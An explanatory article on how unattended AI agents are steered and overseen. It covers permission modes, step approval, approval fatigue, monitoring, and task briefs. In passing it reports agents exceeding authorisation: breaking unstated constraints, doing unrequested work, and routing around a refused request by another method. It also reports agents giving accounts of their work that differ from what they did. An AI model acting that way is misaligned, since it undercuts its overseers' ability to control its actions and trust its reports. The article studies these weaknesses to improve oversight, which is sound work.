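# Steering AI agents that work unattended, and how prompting them differs from prompting a chat model

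## What an unattended agent is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs code, edits files or uses websites in a loop until it judges the task finished. A plain chat model only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. With an agent, one instruction can set off dozens or hundreds of actions before anyone reads the result. An agent works unattended when nobody is there to answer its questions or approve its steps while it runs.

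Most of what people know about steering such agents comes from software development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in its usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through its public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. An unattended agent's mistakes are also unusually easy to catch and undo in programming, because tests can check a change within minutes and version control can restore a file to its earlier state. Email and payments have neither safeguard, so lessons from programming may not apply to them.

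### The loop

All the main products use the same mechanism. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and then control returns to the user.

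That last message ends the loop, whether it is a completion report or a question. If it is a question and the person who could answer has gone home, the work stops until morning.

The user's words are a small part of what the model receives. Codex puts the user's request last, after a system prompt (general instructions from the product's maker, which outrank the user's), definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask before running a command, the contents of any instruction files, and a note of the folder it is working in.

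Companies use the word "turn" for different things. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, a turn is one round trip from model to tool and back. In Bolin's account, it is everything from the user's message to the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. GitHub counts each call to the model as one turn. So "turn" means different things in "a cap of thirty turns" and "a turn lasting forty-five minutes". "Run" is a safer word for everything an agent does between receiving a task and returning a result.

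Because the harness resends the history at every step, the prompt keeps growing and can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. A person who is following along can repeat a lost instruction as soon as the agent strays from it, but in an unattended run the loss can go unnoticed until the end. Larger windows only postpone the problem. According to Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, even a window of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) fills up, and models get worse well before the limit. For very long jobs, Osmani reports, Anthropic found summaries insufficient and had the harness start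 a fresh session from a written handoff file.

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons in each response. More reasoning adds depth but takes longer and costs more. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its job. In Anthropic's developer kit, a subagent begins without the main agent's history and returns only its final answer. The main agent is then in roughly the same position as the absent user, because it sees the report but not the work behind it.

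### One failing test, in a chat and in a run

Suppose a programmer's login module, in a file called auth.ts, fails three of its tests, which are small programs that check whether the module behaves as expected. The tests are out of date. They expect a login to expire after thirty minutes, but last week the team decided on sixty.

In a chat window, the programmer pastes in the code and the error messages. The model suggests setting the expiry back to thirty minutes, which is sensible given what it has been shown. The programmer replies that sixty is right and the tests need changing, and the model's next answer changes them. The correction took one sentence, and no file had changed yet. If the programmer had missed the mistake while reading, they could still have caught it while copying the change into the file or running the tests. These chances to catch a mistake are a side effect of the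 chat model being unable to act by itself, which means a person has to carry out each step.

In Anthropic's example, an agent needs only the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" to do the same job. The model first runs the tests through the harness, and three fail. It then reads auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a message with no tool call: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

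Put the outdated tests into this sequence and every step can go through just as smoothly. The agent sets the expiry to thirty minutes, the tests pass, and the report about them is accurate. The product now logs people out too early. The fact that would have changed the fix was in the programmer's head, and between the first message and the last there was no point at which it could get out. The programmer can still object afterwards, but must then reverse a finished change, and in a longer run the agent would have built other work on top of it. With nobody present, the programmer's knowledge has to enter before the run, in the instruction, or after it, in the review. (The agent might also find the decision for itself, if the team had written it down somewhere the agent looks.)

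The end of a run doesn't show that the agent has finished its task. GitHub's command-line agent emits an "idle" signal when its loop stops, but its documentation describes this signal as mechanical, showing only that processing has ended. A separate signal for task completion is sent only on a best-effort basis. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to one of the company's 2026 models, the model occasionally ends a long session by announcing the next command without issuing it. A user at the keyboard can type "continue" and lose only a few seconds, but an unattended run ends there with the work half done.

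### Attended and unattended

Whether an agent is attended depends on the arrangement around it. The model can be identical in both cases. Anthropic's developer kit makes this visible, since the same model runs under any of several permission modes:

| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to use a tool |
|---|---|
| Default | Calls without prior approval go to whatever approval step the developer has built; if there is none, the harness refuses them |
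| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands go ahead; other commands follow the default rule |
| Auto | A classifier, itself a model, approves or refuses in the person's place |
| Don't ask | Pre-approved tools run and the harness refuses everything else, including the tool for asking the user a question |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs without asking; Anthropic reserves this for isolated environments |

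The default mode suits a run where someone is present to approve actions. "Don't ask" and "bypass permissions" both let a run proceed with nobody there, but they handle unforeseen actions in opposite ways.

The model does not automatically detect whether a user is watching. Anthropic therefore suggests that developers of autonomous systems add a reminder: "The user is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". Without it, the model may stop and wait for approval that never comes. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask when the answer could materially change the result, so it sometimes stops when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Asking is helpful when the user is there to answer, but it can leave an unattended task idle overnight. OpenAI supplies wording to make the model continue.

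Many arrangements fall between constant attendance and none. A harness can give the agent a tool for messaging the user during the run, so that a partial result or a warning arrives early. The harness can also check on the run at intervals through scheduled jobs, which Anthropic recommends considering for long work. Some systems let the agent pause for a decision. Osmani describes platforms that can pause an agent for hours without using compute, keeping its memory and pending action intact until somebody approves.

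The user may also be able to write to the agent while it works. GitHub's *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK* distinguishes a message that redirects the current work from one that waits until the work is over. Chat products now have a similar feature. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT* describes a button for adding a correction while the model is still preparing a long answer. Chatting and delegating are therefore less distinct than they were.

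A message sent in the middle of a run still gives less control than a reply in a chat. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* explains that, with the GPT-6 models, the system first queues the message, and an acknowledgment does not mean that the model has acted on it. The message cannot undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. For example, "leave the old folder alone" comes too late if the agent deleted the folder a minute earlier.

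The important factor in all these cases is how soon a person's answer can take effect compared with how fast the agent acts. If an agent makes one change a minute and its user checks once an hour, the user finds about sixty changes each time, and the later ones may depend on the earlier ones. The user is still checking the agent's work, but only in batches.

### How long agents run

Anthropic tells developers that a single hard request to Claude Fable 5 can take many minutes, that autonomous runs can last for hours, and that the model completes some runs lasting several days. Such figures are easy to misread because an agent "working for eight hours" can mean three things: eight hours pass on the clock, the task would take a skilled person eight hours, or the agent goes eight hours between human messages.

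Many of the best-known numbers about agents measure how long a task would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, defines an agent's "time horizon" by how long a task takes a human expert, and adds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's usage figures are also in human time. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts the share who had delegated more than eight hours of human work at 25.6%. These thresholds are rough because a model estimated the durations and nobody timed a person doing the tasks.

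Clock time can also mislead, because agents run side by side. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, or about 46 hours of running time per researcher in a 24-hour day. More than two thirds of them had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. These figures don't show that any single agent ran for long or that its output was good.

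Of the three quantities, the gap between human messages matters most for steering, because it limits how long a misunderstanding can spread before anyone corrects it. It is also the hardest to find in published data. Anthropic's usage study comes close. It found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, but that figure is from early 2026 and covers only interactive sessions. Human task time matters more for the review afterwards, because an agent that does a day's work in forty minutes leaves its user a day's work to check.

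One project from September 2026 shows how far apart the three can be. An Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which means that it wrote out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This took eleven days of clock time. A rough comparison for the human time is the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's existing project to formalise the theorem, for which he had planned five years, as Spektrum's *Lean-Beweisprüfer* reports. The comparison is only rough because the model formalised an older proof from the 1990s, while the human project follows a more modern one, as Buzzard notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), the blog post that acknowledges Anthropic's result. On the time between human messages, Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, relays Anthropic's description of "limited human guidance". That could mean a handful of messages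 at the start or one every morning, and the model would have worked unattended for much longer stretches in the first case.

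## Approving each step compared with reviewing the result

How long an agent works between human messages depends largely on when a person checks its work. In step approval, the agent waits for a person's approval before acting. In live monitoring, the agent acts without waiting while a person watches and can interrupt. In after-the-fact review, a person judges the finished work rather than each action.

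If the agent that was about to cut the login expiry from sixty minutes to thirty needs approval for each step, the harness shows the programmer the proposed edit and changes the file only if they approve. Every request interrupts the programmer, and the agent can't continue until they answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer for whom this defeats the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

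Under live monitoring, the programmer sees a feed of the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes. They might read that the agent considers sixty minutes a mistake and stop it before it makes the edit. But if they look ten seconds too late, the edit is already in the file, and they can only prevent later actions. The programmer therefore has to pay attention for the whole run.

After-the-fact review gives the programmer a diff (a line-by-line listing of what changed), test results and the agent's report. Here the diff is one number in one line. If the programmer notices it, they can keep the change out of the product, which is usually good enough for code. But they cannot recall an email the agent sent while working. The programmer does all the reviewing at the end, and there is more to review when the agent has done more work.

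Reviewing the result afterward is the main option for an unattended run, because approving each step and monitoring live both require someone to be present. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely for an answer. The paper's design rules include never letting a running harness answer its own approval request. This is sensible because a lack of response isn't consent, but it means an approval request can stall a run just as a question can.

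### Supervisory control and levels of autonomy

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control describes a person supervising an automated system, such as an aircraft autopilot or an industrial robot. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its five stages. In Plan, the supervisor works out what the system can do and sets goals, limits and a strategy. In Teach, they turn the plan into instructions the system can carry out. In Monitor, they check whether it is on course, and in Intervene, they revise the instructions or take more direct control. In Learn, they review what happened to improve the next plan. A short loop runs from Intervene back to Teach during the job, and a long one runs from Intervene through Learn to the next Plan.

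Sheridan's Monitor stage includes both watching the work live and assessing the results afterward. Step approval gives the person a chance to intervene at every action, so they don't have to spot a problem in a stream of activity. In an unattended run, nobody is there to intervene, so a correction has to wait for another run.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, from least to most autonomous, by the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

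| User's role | Who leads the work | What the user can do during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user, with the agent helping on request | Control the whole workflow; the agent acts only on the user's request or approval |
| Collaborator | User and agent, each with tasks of their own | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over a task |
| Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, possibly without any means of taking over |
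| Approver | The agent | Respond when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| Observer | The agent | Read the activity log, or switch everything off |

Someone watching a live feed could be a collaborator, who can change the work, or an observer, who can only end it, though both may see the same screen. The table also shows how demanding ordinary step approval is. In this scheme, the agent consults an approver only about obstacles and consequential actions, whereas some harnesses require approval for nearly every command.

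These roles describe the run itself and leave out the review that follows. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) include that review for software by defining levels according to what a human still approves. At level 3, a human approves individual commands or risky steps, and at level 4, the finished result, such as a pull request (a proposed change awaiting acceptance into the shared code). They consider the move to level 4 important for security because flaws can then reach shared systems before anyone has checked them. The levels describe how people use an agent, so one product can work at several of them.

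### What developers do in practice

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on tasks from their own projects. Each worked for about forty minutes, thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise their agents. The researchers derived seven stages from the sessions and diagrams: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

The process differs most from Sheridan's account at the start. An autopilot's supervisor has to translate the plan into commands, but a coding agent can act on the plan as written, so the first round of teaching happened during planning. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Teaching remained a separate step only for corrections, after a review revealed a problem. The plan therefore matters more, because the supervisor no longer translates it and loses that chance to notice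 gaps. Many developers compensated by going over the plan several times, often with the agent, before letting it start.

Participants also distinguished waiting from monitoring. While the agent worked, some read its output and others turned to something else. One planned the next task, and another did other work or watched YouTube. Some read for a while, left, and came back to stop the agent if something looked badly wrong. Each stretch of waiting is a short unattended run, even if the developer stays at the desk.

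The remaining stages come after execution. Review became a separate stage, in which developers read diffs, ran tests and tried out the new feature. If something was wrong, they instructed the agent again or made the change themselves (Manual Fix), usually because typing it was quicker than explaining it. Update Assets replaces Sheridan's Learn. The developer writes the lesson into a file that the agent will read on later runs, instead of only remembering it.

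Park and colleagues acknowledge that the study has limits. Forty minutes is too short to show how anyone supervises a run of several days. People who know a researcher is watching may also work differently. The researchers explained Sheridan's framework before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced how participants divided their work.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight. Two come before the agent starts: a priori control (setting limits and general instructions) and co-planning (working out the approach with the agent). The other two are real-time monitoring and post hoc review. Participants discussed review most. Monitoring was rare, and most participants never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked.

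The researchers suspect that this was because the developers had cut their work into small tasks, which agents finished quickly. The interviews suggest two further reasons. The agent's account of what it was doing did not always match what it did, so reading it was an unreliable way to catch mistakes. And when developers did spot a mistake, redirecting the agent often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start over. Watching is less useful if the usual remedy is a restart, though it still saves the time the agent would have spent going the wrong way.

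Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most had generous budgets and early access to tools. The researchers also asked separately about the time before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect their questions. The interviews date from mid-2025, when participants delegated relatively small tasks. On longer runs, catching a mistake early is more valuable, but there is also far more to watch.

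The survey by Salerno and colleagues is consistent with the finding on monitoring if developers often check on an agent but seldom watch it steadily. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. Respondents could choose several answers, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Developers who sometimes stop an agent may not be watching it steadily, since an occasional glance is enough to do that.

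### Does step approval keep a person in control?

Requiring an agent to ask before each step is meant to prevent it from doing anything its user would have forbidden. This works only if the user reads each request, understands it, and would refuse a bad one. Otherwise, an approval doesn't show that the user judged the step acceptable.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstate their care, so they may read less carefully than they report. They do seem to focus their attention where it is most useful, since 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

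Some people stop reading because they have turned the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let all actions through automatically. The alternative, according to the paper, is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. (These are reports of accidents, so they don't tell us how often automatic approval ends well.)

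How well a user understands an approval request depends on what it displays, which is often very little. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, so the user has to guess. Claude Code by default shows the raw command, which a technical user can judge but others typically can't. Harnesses mostly use more informative displays for file edits and whole plans, while an ordinary request shows a single line of command text.

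Even an expert can't always judge a command by reading it. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 31 of the 290 reports on file accidents, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The explanation next to the command can also mislead the reviewer, because the agent's own model writes it and may give a reassuring reason for a dangerous action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore recommends that the harness put its own warning above the agent's explanation.

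In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people refuse bad requests. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant's requests were in plain language, so jargon was not an obstacle. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action approved about 94% of the actions the task required and 96 of the 238 (40%) that went beyond it.

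The participants were plainly not clicking at random, yet they approved two in five unrequested actions. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might well welcome, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, participants approved about a third of the unrequested actions. The task was also a simulation, so nobody's money or privacy was at stake.

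The agent must also respect a refusal. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who rejected several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different method. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limit they had meant to set. Someone who rejects a command may be objecting to that command alone or to the whole approach, and current approval prompts make it hard to say which.

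### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, which looks like strong evidence against step approval. It describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic was introducing a feature that lets a model approve actions in the user's place, so it had a reason to prefer this explanation.

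The rate is also what one would expect if most requests were harmless. A coding agent asks to run tests, list a folder or install a package that the project already uses, and a careful reader would say yes to nearly all of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one request in fifty is bad. Three very different supervisors then arrive at the same overall rate:

| Supervisor | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | All requests approved |
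|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every bad request | 95% | 0% | 93% |
| Behaves like the people in Yan's experiment | 94% | 40% | 93% |
| Answers without reading, nearly always yes | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The approval rate for bad requests alone distinguishes careful review from approval without reading. Researchers can measure it by planting such requests, as Yan did, or by going back over real sessions and labelling what each request would have done. Timing the approvals would also help, because people who take no longer over a deletion than over a folder listing are probably reading neither request.

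Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude attempted something beyond what the user had authorised, all from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. Anthropic reports only the total, not the number in each group, which would give at least a rough idea of how often approval works.

Both explanations are probably partly true, since many requests are harmless and many people have told researchers that they skim. But Anthropic writes that switching to the automatic mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who really does examine every action.

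### Watching for rare failures

More diligence might not solve the problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the people who oversee industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Watching for unlikely faults is therefore a job for an automatic alarm. But then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators don't closely watch equipment that has worked well for a long time.

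Plant managers traditionally made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" has the same weakness, because a person can do it without thinking about the step.

Bainbridge also described the preparation a person needs before stepping in. Operators sometimes came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. When an agent interrupts a user after three hours, the user has had no such preparation. They see one request and know little of what led to it, and the agent is idle until they answer.

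Unlike a quiet control panel, an agent's feed shows a constant stream of text. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, so overload may matter more than boredom. But failures are still rare among many harmless actions, and they become rarer as agents improve. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that Bainbridge's ironies had persisted even as technology became faster and more reliable.

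Reviewing the result lets people choose when to concentrate, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants readily noticed an agent's faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed silent defects while feeling confident. Bainbridge had concluded decades earlier that automatic systems should fail obviously.

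### Asking less often

One response is to ask for approval rarely and at points that matter. Each request would then stand out, and nobody would have to watch in between. Experienced users seem to like this idea. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 of them, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Hedwig* also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during the task over a single confirmation at the end.

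These preferences don't show that people catch more when an agent asks less, and Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt it. In a second group, a model handled the clearest cases, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. Participants approved 46% of the out-of-task requests, compared with 40% among those who had to decide on every request. A third group set their own rules in advance and received about 11 prompts each. They approved two thirds of the out-of-task requests that reached them, but their rules determined which requests they saw, so their rate is only roughly comparable. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire anyone, and the result might be different after several hundred.

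If an agent checks in only when a step is risky, something has to judge the risk, and Bainbridge's question about alarms applies again: who notices when one fails to sound? Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, adjusts its check-ins to a developer's past approvals and refusals. They tested it on 11 write operations, using the simulated history of a cautious developer. Hedwig checked in on six, including all four that a judging model had marked as needing a person. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, checked in twice and missed two of those four. The test shows that an agent can time its questions better, but no human had to answer them. Learning from approvals is also risky. Salerno and colleagues point out that people may approve several requests in a row because they are tired or facing a deadline, and a system that mistakes this for a preference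 will ask even less.

Milestone check-ins happen whether or not anything looks wrong. They can catch an agent that has started in the wrong direction before it builds much on the mistake. They can't stop it from deleting something between milestones, so they suit work in which each step is reversible.

The user is certain to be present only at the start of an unattended run, so some systems, such as the coding agent Devin, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. The user reads one document before the agent starts work and can see how the steps fit together, which they can't see when approving commands one at a time. But the agent may not follow the approved plan. In the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, developers complained of agents that changed the criteria partway through or added work nobody had asked for. The user therefore still has to compare the result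 with the plan.

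## What the opening instruction must contain

A plan or task brief (the written instruction that starts one run) lets the user compare the result with what they asked for, but only on the points it mentions. In a chat, the user can supply whatever is missing in the next message, but an unattended agent has to guess. If it guesses wrong about who will read a summary, the slides it makes from that summary and the email it writes to accompany them will also suit the wrong reader.

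One participant in the study by Park and colleagues said that a plan can't capture everything they intend, that the agent fills in some of it "by guessing", and that the guesses show up only in review. Another said most corrections were needed because they had failed to tell the agent something.

Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to using agents for office work, describes how an early mistake spreads. An agent preparing next year's budget reads the spreadsheets, works out current rates of spending, projects them forward and writes a summary. If it misreads one rate, every projection that depends on it is wrong. Anthropic adds that the model can catch such a mistake by checking its own results, which is plausible because the right number is in the spreadsheet. But if the user forgot to mention that one department will close in March, checking the figures against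 the spreadsheet won't reveal the problem.

### Why no brief covers everything

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each side must do in every possible situation. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee every situation, describing the ones they do foresee takes time, and some of what they want (good workmanship, say) is hard to put into words that a court could apply.

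Contracts between people work anyway, because law, trade custom and common sense supply many of the terms the document leaves out. A builder who signs a one-page agreement to fit a kitchen knows that the gas must be off before the old cooker comes out, and that the customer's crockery shouldn't be thrown away. If the builder is still unsure about something, they can ring the customer.

An agent has some of this background, because it has learned a great deal about how people usually do things and can read the project's files. But it wasn't at last week's meeting about the login expiry, and in an unattended run it can't ask anyone. A brief should therefore focus on what is specific to the job and not written down elsewhere, and give the agent some basis for deciding cases nobody foresaw.

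A model can meet some requirements that its prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements, twenty each for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for a job, and they checked the answers against all twenty. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as a warning about the weather.

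Prompt writers don't seem to know which requirements they can safely leave out. In one study, models met 65.2% of requirements taken from existing prompts even when the prompt didn't state them. Relying on a model to guess correctly is also risky over time. When a new version replaced the old one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

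The models in this study (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 in the main comparison) are old, and each produced a single answer instead of working through a run. The stronger models guessed better, so current ones probably do better than these. The weakness on special cases is more likely to last, because a better model still can't work out one company's exceptions from general practice. Stating everything doesn't solve the problem either, because the models followed fewer of their instructions when a prompt contained many.

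### What agents do with a gap

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test with newer models and real tool use. It used 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs, each written in seven versions. One version was complete. The other six left the goal, the context (which inputs to use, and how to produce or submit the result) or the constraints (what the agent may do and which data it may open) ambiguous or missing. Five models were run in four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so in that respect the runs were unattended.

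The researchers separately scored whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to the constraints, including any its instructions had left out. A run succeeded only if the agent did both.

| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
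| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

If the opening instruction leaves out the goal, the user will probably notice the failure, because the agent usually doesn't finish the work. When the instruction left out the constraints, agents finished about as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke the rules. A user who looked only at the output could easily mistake such a run for a success.

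The zero is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had planted tools that broke the rules, for example by opening protected data, so the agents always had an opportunity to go wrong. In everyday work, many unwritten rules never come into play. Still, the agents evidently did not work out the restrictions for themselves, and they rarely asked about them, perhaps because they had no reason to suspect that any existed. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state permitted operations and data first, then the required result, then the inputs.

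Runs with ambiguous context used about 181,000 tokens on average, compared with 107,000 for runs with complete instructions, plausibly because agents spent effort finding and comparing possible sources. Stronger models didn't reliably make up for incomplete instructions. The two GPT models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth out of five, on average, with incomplete ones.

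*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could already do and deleted parts of the instructions. In one set of 100 tasks using tools from a range of services, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the shortened versions, and 78% when a simulated user answered its questions. The researchers deliberately filled half the set with versions that agents had always failed in trials, so these numbers don't measure the effect of ordinary carelessness in writing instructions.

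The type of missing information made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.7% of the versions that lacked a constraint and 40.8% of those that lacked an input, but 91.7% of those that lacked background, such as the meaning of a piece of jargon. (The percentages suggest that only a dozen or so versions were of this last type.)

The two studies seem to disagree about vague wording. Huang and colleagues found that agents did worse with missing information than with ambiguous information, whichever part of the task it concerned. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase can be worse than nothing. Agents told to use "the file" or "an appropriate color" often made a confident, wrong assumption, but they noticed an outright gap more easily. This may be because the vague phrases in Pu's study gave no information and only hid the gap, while many ambiguous versions in Huang's still included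 the right answer among several candidates. So a user who hasn't settled a detail does better to say that it is open, or to list the acceptable options, than to ask for "a suitable format".

### The parts of a brief

The guides from Anthropic and OpenAI recommend much the same contents as the developers in Park and colleagues' study. One of those developers writes only "the situation, the success criteria, and the cautions", which is a reasonable minimum. The fuller list below draws partly on 102 Reddit discussions that the researchers selected for having a lot about supervising agents. Those developers described what they write, but nobody tested whether it helps. The companies know their models well, but they publish few figures to support this advice.

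The outcome is what the user wants to exist or be true at the end. Without it, the agent receives only a verb such as "improve" or "look into" and has to choose its own goal. OpenAI's *Model guidance*, written for GPT-5.5, gives the example of resolving a customer's issue from start to finish. Success there means that the agent has used the policy and account data to decide whether the customer is eligible, taken any permitted action before replying, and listed what it did and what blocked it. The example leaves the method to the agent. Steps belong in a brief when the method itself matters, such as when a company must calculate a metric exactly the same way every time. Otherwise, as Anthropic points out, a list of steps can limit the agent to the approach its user happened to think of.

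Stating the reason for the task and who it is for helps the agent handle whatever the other instructions don't cover. Anthropic's template for Claude Fable 5 puts three facts before the request: the larger task, who it is for, and what the result will enable them to do. An agent that knows a summary is for a board deciding whether to enter a market can work out, without being told, that the summary should include last year's price war.

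A test of completion prevents the agent from stopping too early or carrying on too long. One developer in the Reddit discussions writes in a single line that the task is done when a named test passes and nothing outside a named file has changed, and that anything else the agent might do is "a rabbit hole". The test has to be one the user would accept as proof. "All three tests pass" would have been a poor test for the login module because the tests were out of date. Work without automatic tests can still have a checkable end point, such as totals that agree with the ledger or a memo that answers a list of questions.

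Constraints limit how the agent may do the work, including which files it may change, which data it may use and how much it may spend. Another developer writes a "change contract" before starting, listing the allowed files, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch. OpenAI advises keeping words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. For matters of judgement, such as when to keep searching, it prefers decision rules.

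Non-goals rule out related work that the agent might reasonably think the user would welcome. Developers write them as plain prohibitions: don't start this, don't rewrite that, preserve the other thing. They are useful because an agent may do work nobody requested, and a diligent agent is, if anything, more likely to do so than a lazy one. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email nobody asked for and, at higher effort settings, may tidy up code beyond the bug it was asked to fix.

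The brief should also include where to find the relevant material and which source to trust if two conflict. "Use the latest dataset", an example from Pu and colleagues' study, doesn't specify which dataset to use or where it is stored. An example of the desired result is often the best material to provide. Developers recommend writing "the example you wish worked" and having the agent build towards it, and some supply pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English) for the agent to fill in. For a written report, Anthropic suggests sharing an early draft and the final version of a previous report, so that the agent can infer the user's standards from the changes.

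Finally, the instruction must specify the result's length, layout, file type and location. Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that models often guess general formatting correctly, so this part can be short. It needs to be precise when later use depends on the format, for example when a colleague will paste the table into a slide or a program will read the file.

### Finding the gaps before the run

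Knowing the parts doesn't help with a fact that the user has never thought of writing down. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar of the company's technical staff, uses a familiar scheme to sort what a user knows. Known knowns are what goes into the prompt. Known unknowns are questions the user knows they haven't settled. Unknown knowns are things the user would recognise on sight but finds too obvious to write down. Unknown unknowns are things the user hasn't considered at all. The sixty-minute login expiry was an unknown known, because the programmer would have objected immediately to thirty minutes but had no reason to bring it up.

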